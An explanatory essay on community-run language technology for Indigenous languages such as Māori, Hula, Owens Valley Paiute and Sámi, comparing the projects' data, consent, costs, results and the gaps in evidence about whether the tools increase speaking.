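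Some developers who share their work freely are also dissatisfied with existing licences. Moshagen, Antonsen and colleagues have spent years building Sámi language tools that companies and speakers can use under open licences. Their article *Indigenous language technology in the age of machine learning* (2024) draws heavily on the CARE principles and discusses the shortcomings of software and data licences. An ordinary open licence can require a company to credit the developers, but it does not require the company to ask a Sámi body before selling a chatbot to schools, or to have a speaker check what the chatbot writes.

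Moshagen and colleagues also worry about the spread of machine-made text in Indigenous languages. Better data licences would do little to stop this, because they bind only people who use a particular dataset, and anyone can publish text from a chatbot. Rules for chatbots and websites would have more effect.

Outsiders can sometimes check a result without receiving the data. A researcher who doubted Te Hiku's scores could send the station a rival recogniser, and the station could run it on the private recordings and report the word error rate. An independent Māori linguist could listen to a random sample of the recordings on site and check the transcripts. These checks would take a few days of the station's time, and they wouldn't let outsiders study the recordings for their own purposes. But they would answer the most important scientific question, whether the published scores are correct,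 while keeping the elders' recordings at the station.

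## What community-run language projects have achieved and what they cost

Te Hiku Media can decide who tests its speech recogniser because it collected the recordings, employs the people who transcribe them and owns a computer that can train a model on the data. Few communities have all of that. Other projects have worked with a WhatsApp group, a hand-written grammar or recordings of one woman's voice, and have usually built something smaller.

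### How Te Hiku Media got its recordings

The station began in December 1990 and belongs to five tribes of New Zealand's far north. Its history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), describes how presenters interviewed elders who were native speakers and staff taped community meetings. They wanted to broadcast the Māori spoken in the region and keep a record of it. The station had thousands of hours of speech before anyone there thought of machine learning.

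On 30 May 2013 the station's staff met elders and other native speakers at a tribal meeting place, where they passed two resolutions that guided its digital work. Its mission became to spread Māori, especially that of the far north, and this later settled an argument about software. Some 84% of the tribes' members live elsewhere, so the station opened an online archive in 2014. By 2017 it had digitised its old audio and was transcribing interviews with elders, marking the local phrases for learners. The transcription took so long that staff looked for a way to automate it, which led to the speech recogniser.

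A New Zealand government fund paid for the first version from 2018. In 2019 the station won a much larger state science grant for Papa Reo, a project to build language tools that smaller Indigenous communities could also use. Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes Papa Reo as a seven-year programme and the only one of its kind not led by a university.

To train the recogniser, the station needed recordings of people reading known phrases aloud. Staff first explained the plan to elders, won their support and recorded them at the station. This was too slow, and the training data also had to include children, learners and middle-aged speakers. The station then ran a public campaign, and more than 2,500 people signed up to read over 200,000 phrases in ten days, according to Lee. They gave their recordings under the station's Kaitiakitanga licence. Because the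 station asked both the elders and each reader, it obtained better consent than most projects do.

Nearly 400 hours of labelled speech went into the first recogniser. Spread over 2,500 people, that is less than ten minutes each. To collect the same amount, a Haida project would need more than 40 hours from each fluent speaker, because there are fewer than ten.

### A release that Te Hiku held back

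By 2024 the training data had grown to about 5,000 hours. Two or three language specialists and three or four engineers review each new version, first separately and then together. The specialists check the transcripts as well as the word error rate, because the error rate can improve while the Māori gets worse. If they think a version is not ready, the station doesn't release it.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes a speech recogniser that tended to lose text when a second person started talking. Specialists assembled an hour of radio news in which a presenter alternates with interviewees, and corrected the transcripts by hand. Engineers then made extra training material by joining recordings of different speakers. The next version lost less text and had a lower word error rate.

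The new recogniser also had trouble with an accent that earlier versions had handled. Native speakers in the far north pronounce *wh* as *h*, so *whakarongo* ("listen") sounds like *hakarongo*, although the spelling stays the same. The new version sometimes wrote *whakamua* ("forward") as *haka mua*, which makes no sense. It had also begun to confuse *ko* and *kua*, two words that can open a sentence. The team decided that the second problem could wait, since either word was grammatical, but it would not release a recogniser that could no longer handle the accent of the people it was for.

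The engineers suspected that the fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to help with bilingual speech, because English speakers usually write an *h* sound with the letter *h*. To balance the English, they added about 90 hours from the volunteer campaign, which included many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The fault went away and the error rate fell further.

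This is the best-documented case of community control changing a result. A developer who looked only at the error rate would probably have released the faulty version, and people in the far north would have got worse transcripts than before. The team doesn't say how long the repair took, and it made two changes at once, so nobody can tell which one worked. But the delay evidently led to a better recogniser, even when judged by error rate alone.

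### Voices for two people

Te Hiku has also built synthetic voices, prompted by two people. One was a woman who cannot speak and wanted to talk to her friends and family in Māori. The other was a legally blind man whose work on reviving Hawaiian suffered because his software could not read the language to him.

A convincing synthetic voice usually takes many hours of recordings from one person. *Work in Progress* (Keith, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) describes a team that had 5.5 hours from a Māori man, 2.4 hours from a Māori woman and 58 minutes from a Hawaiian woman. The team first trained a model on 99 hours of public-domain recordings of a Spanish speaker, because Spanish shares most of its sounds with Māori. Blind Māori had already been making do with Spanish screen readers. The team then fine-tuned the model on the recordings of the Māori man, the Māori woman and the Hawaiian woman in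 turn.

The Māori man's synthetic voice takes up about 20 megabytes and runs on a portable speech device with no internet connection. Consent was about as clear as it can be, because all three Polynesian speakers co-authored the paper. A reviewer heard the Hawaiian voice stress some longer words as a Māori speaker would, a trace of the borrowed data. The team had not yet collected ratings from native speakers, so the quality of all three voices is uncertain.

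### The Waikato voice

Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng made the synthetic voice in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from recordings of one woman, Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher. According to IEEE Spectrum's account, which Telkom University reposted, Katipa first read from books for 4.5 hours. Keegan's brother Peter, a Māori linguist, then wrote a list of sentences and words, including very rare ones, to fill the gaps. After cleaning the recordings, the team had 7 hours and 45 minutes of audio.

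Eng got much better results by converting the text into symbols for sounds before training. In Māori, *keke* (cake), *kēkē* (armpit) and *kekē* (to creak) differ only in vowel length. Because the symbols show how each word sounds, the software doesn't have to learn this from a few hours of speech. Eng adapted an existing set of Māori rules for the conversion, then tried three open-source systems and chose one that can run offline.

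Katipa's synthetic voice had a word error rate of 6.78%. This rate is usually the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the voice, and *Development of Community-Oriented Text-to-Speech Models for Māori ‘Avaiki Nui (Cook Islands Māori)* describes a test of that kind. The voice also did well with people. When 68 fluent speakers, some of them Katipa's relatives, heard real and synthetic clips, they told them apart 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

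Google paid for Eng's and Katipa's work with a gift it offered in an unsolicited email, which Keegan at first took for a hoax. The gift had no conditions, and the University of Waikato calls it substantial without giving the amount. Catalyst IT, a Wellington company, donated a year of hosting and computing. Keegan says that Indigenous people must build their own language technology because no large company will save their languages. Accepting Google's money is consistent with that view because Google got no share of the result, but other communities can't count on a similar offer.

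Nobody has settled who will look after the voice. In 1News' *What is real?* (2025), Keegan said that in law a speaker gives up the right to her voice. In the later Spectrum account, he said that the voice belongs to Katipa under ordinary intellectual property rules. Who owns it presumably depends on what she signed. In both accounts, Keegan thinks the legal question is the wrong one. He wants guardianship to pass to Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, so that they can protect the voice for her descendants.

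In September 2025 the university expected the voice to be ready in a couple of months. In May 2026 it was ready, but Keegan was still talking to the tribes and had not released it. Community control has probably delayed public use by some months. That delay seems small given that nobody can withdraw the voice once other people have copies, but it does make learners in the region wait.

### Projects in Canada and the United States

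In 2022 Aidan Pine and colleagues described synthetic voices they had built for Kanien'kéha (Mohawk), Gitksan and SENĆOŦEN, three Indigenous languages in Canada. In their early tests on English, a newer kind of model trained on one hour of speech sounded about as natural as an older kind trained on ten. Many communities cannot gather ten hours of recordings, but one hour may already exist in an archive.

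First Languages AI Reality, an initiative at the Mila research institute in Quebec, works on speech recognition for Indigenous languages across North America. Its co-founder Michael Running Wolf used to work on Amazon's Alexa. Its "language in a box" is a portable device that teaches a spoken course and can be set up for different languages. This would suit communities that have poor internet access or don't want their lessons on a company's server. Running Wolf told Smithsonian magazine that having more speakers is "the sole objective here". The magazine gives no figures for how many people have used the device or what they learned, so it is unclear whether the initiative is meeting that objective.

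### A corpus from a WhatsApp group

Hula has about 10,000 speakers in Papua New Guinea. The community has WhatsApp groups for canoe racing, church, history and language. While discussing a long-running Bible translation, members of the language group wondered whether AI could speed it up. This would require a corpus, so a member with some technical training used AI coding tools to build a website to collect one. *Vavanagi* (Olewale, Merx and Vylomova, 2026) describes how the website works.

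An administrator uploads English sentences, and members of the WhatsApp group translate them in writing, sometimes adding a recording. The group's own administrators review the results and comment on any problems so that somebody can improve the translation. The first 2,000 sentences took two weeks and the next 1,500 took three days. So far 77 translators and four reviewers have produced 12,124 pairs of sentences, and reviewers accepted 91% of first attempts.

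Hula people in the cities, who have more money but speak less Hula, pay into a prize fund. Translators, mostly in the village, earn 0.10 kina a sentence. If every sentence earned the fee, the whole corpus would have cost about 1,200 kina (roughly US$300). The technology, including the web address, cost less than $20.

Those figures leave out most of the work. If each sentence took a minute, the translators worked about 200 hours and earned six kina an hour. The $20 doesn't cover the time of the member who built the site or of the four reviewers. Two of the paper's three authors work at the University of Melbourne, and an Australian research grant supported one of them. The project was still very cheap, but a community without a willing programmer could not repeat it for $20.

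Olewale and colleagues also propose a scale for how much control a community has.

| Level | Who is in charge |
|---|---|
| 1 | Outsiders, who consult the community |
| 2 | Outsiders, with community members supplying data or feedback |
| 3 | The community runs the daily work, but outsiders designed the project |
| 4 | Outsiders start the project, but the community reshapes its aims and methods |
| 5 | The community starts, designs, runs and governs the project |

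They put their own project, Vavanagi, at level 5 and an earlier project on Tsuut'ina, a First Nations language in Alberta, at level 4. They think Vavanagi is the first project at level 5 for a language this small. The scale is useful because people describe everything from a single meeting to full control as "community-based". But it doesn't measure how many members have a say, so a project could reach level 5 with one member making most of the decisions. Vavanagi keeps its records in Firebase, a Google cloud service, so on a strict reading it does not meet OCAP's requirement for possession.

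The group has not trained a model yet. It plans a translator first and then a speech recogniser, for use in markets and with the media. Every Hula sentence in the corpus translates an English one, so a model trained on it may pick up English phrasing, as the models for South Sámi picked up Scandinavian phrasing. Voice recordings of ordinary conversation would help, and the group hopes to let elders who are not used to writing Hula contribute by speaking.

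### Why written rules need less data

Jared Coleman, a computer scientist and member of the Big Pine Paiute Tribe in California, found an archive of his tribe's language, Owens Valley Paiute, with a dictionary and recordings of elders. One of the elders was his great-great-great-grandfather, whom he couldn't understand. The archive had enough material for a person to learn from but far too little to train a machine translator in the usual way. Coleman built an online dictionary, and from 2023 he and two colleagues developed a translator that combines a large language model with a grammar and vocabulary supplied by people. WHYY's *How some endangered language speakers get creative with AI for preservation efforts* reports that Coleman brought in native speakers and teachers to help.

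In a translator of this kind, a user might type "My exhausted brother was gulping water". The language model, which is good at English, simplifies this to something the vocabulary covers, such as "he was drinking water". An ordinary program then looks up each word and applies the grammar's rules for endings and word order. The language model doesn't write the Paiute sentence itself, so it can't invent a word.

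A program with a few rules for combining a subject, a verb and an object can make 1.5 million sentences from 100 nouns, 50 verbs and three tenses (100 × 50 × 100 × 3). All would be grammatical, though many would be silly. A model that learns from examples would have to be trained on enough sentences to learn the same pattern.

Rule-based systems also give speakers more control. When an elder points out a wrong word ending, a programmer can correct one line and fix every sentence that uses it. In a trained model, nobody can identify which number causes the mistake. A community can also keep the rules on its own computer, but it loses some of that control if the system sends the grammar and dictionary to a company's model in a prompt.

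Coleman says the output "will always be grammatical", but grammatical output can still leave out meaning. The translation of the sentence about the brother omitted the exhaustion, the gulping and the brother himself. Smithsonian magazine notes that the tool may take a roundabout route to a meaning, as human learners do. WHYY goes further and reports that the tool doesn't give wrong translations when it lacks an answer, which is true only if omitting part of the meaning doesn't count as wrong. Losing some meaning to keep the grammar correct may suit a beginner who wants to say simple things correctly, but it would serve a court interpreter poorly.

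The Sámi tools show that rule-based software can work well but takes a long time to develop. Moshagen and colleagues describe 20 years of work at a Norwegian university, based on linguistics rather than on learning from text. Translators, teachers and software companies use the tools widely. The group's grammar checker did much better than ChatGPT on the North Sámi test sentences.

But someone has to write the rules, and a small language may have one person who can, or none. That person also has to choose a dialect or write rules for several. A grammar checker can flag a wrong ending, but it can't hold a conversation or tell a story. Rules are also little use for transcribing a noisy tape of an elder, because the software has to handle different accents, pauses and background noise. The people who maintain the Sámi rules work at a university, so speakers have control only to the extent that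 those people listen to them.

### Playing a recording instead of imitating it

Danielle Boyer, an Anishinaabe roboticist, makes the Skobot, a small robot that sits on a child's shoulder. When the child asks how to say something in Anishinaabemowin, software identifies the question and plays a matching recording by a real child. Jacqueline Brixey's chatbot Masheli answers in Choctaw or English using a collection of animal stories.

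This kind of retrieval needs little data because the software only has to find the right item. It also makes consent easier to withdraw. Boyer and Brixey both let people take back their recordings at any time. If the software only plays a recording, deleting the file ends its use, except for any copies. Boyer's team does not sell Skobots to individuals because it wants children to use the robot alongside a class with human teachers.

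Such a robot can say only what somebody has recorded, so one with 1,000 phrases cannot help a child who asks for another. Developers can avoid this limit by having a language model write an answer from the passages that the software finds, but then the model has to know the language. *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development* reports that this method gave reasonable answers in a first trial with an English document. With a Māori document, small models from the same family often replied that they didn't know or produced nonsense. The Waikato team tried to help another model by adding a few Māori sentences with English translations to the prompt, but it answered one question by repeating a single word dozens of times.

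A community could use a stronger commercial model, which would write better Māori. It would then depend on a company that trained its model on Māori-language material without permission, and it might have to send its own documents to that company. Retrieval lets a community control which documents the answers come from, but not which material the model learned Māori from.

### Five projects compared

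First Languages AI Reality and the Canadian voices are not in this table because the comparable details are too sparse.

| | Te Hiku's recogniser | Waikato voice | Vavanagi | Paiute translator | Sámi tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A station that belongs to five tribes | University researchers, in talks with three tribes | Members of a Hula WhatsApp group | A tribal member, with help from speakers and teachers | A half-Indigenous university group |
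| Consent | Elders' support, then each reader's | The speaker's, with guardianship undecided | Members choose to take part | Speakers and teachers choose to take part | Depends on the text, and limited by copyright and privacy |
| Data | About 400 hours, later 5,000 | 7 hours 45 minutes | 12,124 sentence pairs | A dictionary, recordings and grammar rules | Rules and word lists from 20 years' work |
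| What exists | Transcription service and pronunciation app | Offline synthetic voice | Collection website, no model yet | Online dictionary and early translator | Proofing and other language tools |
| Users | The station and approved outsiders | Testers | 77 translators | Number unknown | Translators, teachers and software companies |
| Known cost | $15 million in funding to the station by 2022 | An undisclosed gift and a year's free hosting | Under $20 for technology, plus translators' fees | Unknown | Unknown, but 20 years of skilled work |
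| Refused | Companies' offers, open data and a faulty release | Public release, for now | Nothing on record | Sentences its grammar can't build | Little, since it favours openness |

The costs are not comparable, since Te Hiku's funding covered several products and years of salaries. Even so, most of the expense is clearly people's time. Te Hiku bought its main computer at half price, according to the Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022), but someone still has to spend time listening to an elder's interview and typing out every word. Adding one product can be expensive too. A pronunciation tool that the University of Auckland is developing with Te Hiku received $1 million, according to the university's *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost* (2025).

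None of these projects tried to build a large language model from scratch because, according to the Waikato report, the hardware is too expensive. Meta trained one version of Llama 3.1 on 16,000 processors that cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, so the processors alone cost at least $400 million. Keegan would like separate models for Maniapoto, Tūhoe and other tribes, each trained on its own people's speech. At present that would mean fine-tuning somebody else's model, and the Waikato team's attempts to do this on affordable machines mostly failed.

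### Did community control delay the work or improve it?

Few real comparisons exist. Te Hiku held back one speech recogniser, and the repaired version was better. The Waikato voice was already good when talks with the tribes delayed its release, so the delay gave it legitimacy but did not change its quality.

Olewale and colleagues cite work on Nafsan, a language of Vanuatu, as evidence that community-led documentation can also yield larger and better datasets than visiting linguists do. This is plausible, because a visitor has to spend weeks finding people and earning their trust, while the administrators of the Hula group already knew everyone. But communities that choose to run a project are probably keener than average, so they might have helped a visitor generously too.

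Keeping control can also lower quality, as the Waikato team found when it ran language models on its own campus. Better downloadable models should reduce that loss. A community can already get useful results on its own machines for speech and simple grammar, but open-ended writing is harder.

### What is missing from the record

People seldom publish failures. Suppose 20 communities start projects, 15 run out of money or volunteers, and the other five write papers about tools that work. A reader of those papers will find five successes out of five, though only one in four projects succeeded. Nobody knows the actual success rate for language projects.

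The Waikato report on language models is unusual in publishing page after page of output that makes no sense. It even contains a leftover note asking Keegan what one model's Māori answers are like. The person who ran that test apparently couldn't judge the answers and was waiting for a busy professor to read them. Many abandoned projects may have stalled at the same point. Sunaŵi, a website written by Coleman and many others that grew out of a workshop in June 2026, is collecting examples of good and less good projects, with the drawbacks of each. It could become more useful than another set of success stories if communities contribute their failures.

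The successful projects also had unusual help. Te Hiku started with decades of recordings and then won a grant that otherwise went to universities. If its seven years of funding began in 2019, they end in about 2026, and how well the tools survive after that will be useful evidence. Keegan had a gift from Google and a university post. Even the Hula group had a member who could build software. These cases show that communities can run such projects well, but they are weak evidence of what would happen if a government gave the next 50 communities the same sum.

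Accounts of these projects report hours, sentences and errors, but none reports how many people speak the language more because of the tool. This is the biggest gap, because that result matters most to the communities. One conclusion of the June 2026 workshop was that they "don't want technology; they want their languages to thrive". More people in New Zealand could converse in Māori in 2023 than ever before, but schools, broadcasters and families were also supporting the language throughout, so nobody can say how much Te Hiku's software contributed.

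A language with plenty of learners allows a better test. If 40 evening classes wanted the Waikato voice, the tribes could give it to 20 chosen at random and to the rest six months later. Before the second group got it, a Māori speaker who didn't know which classes had used the voice could talk with every student for ten minutes and grade the conversation. The students could also note how often they had spoken Māori outside class that week.

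Hula has too few classes for that, but the group could use a simpler measure and ask the village's teenagers every year which language they last used with a friend. The project's reviewers noticed that these teenagers often speak Tok Pisin, a national language of Papua New Guinea, with one another, although they understand their parents' Hula. If they still answer Tok Pisin in five years, a corpus of 100,000 sentences won't have done much for Hula as a spoken language, though it would still be a valuable record.
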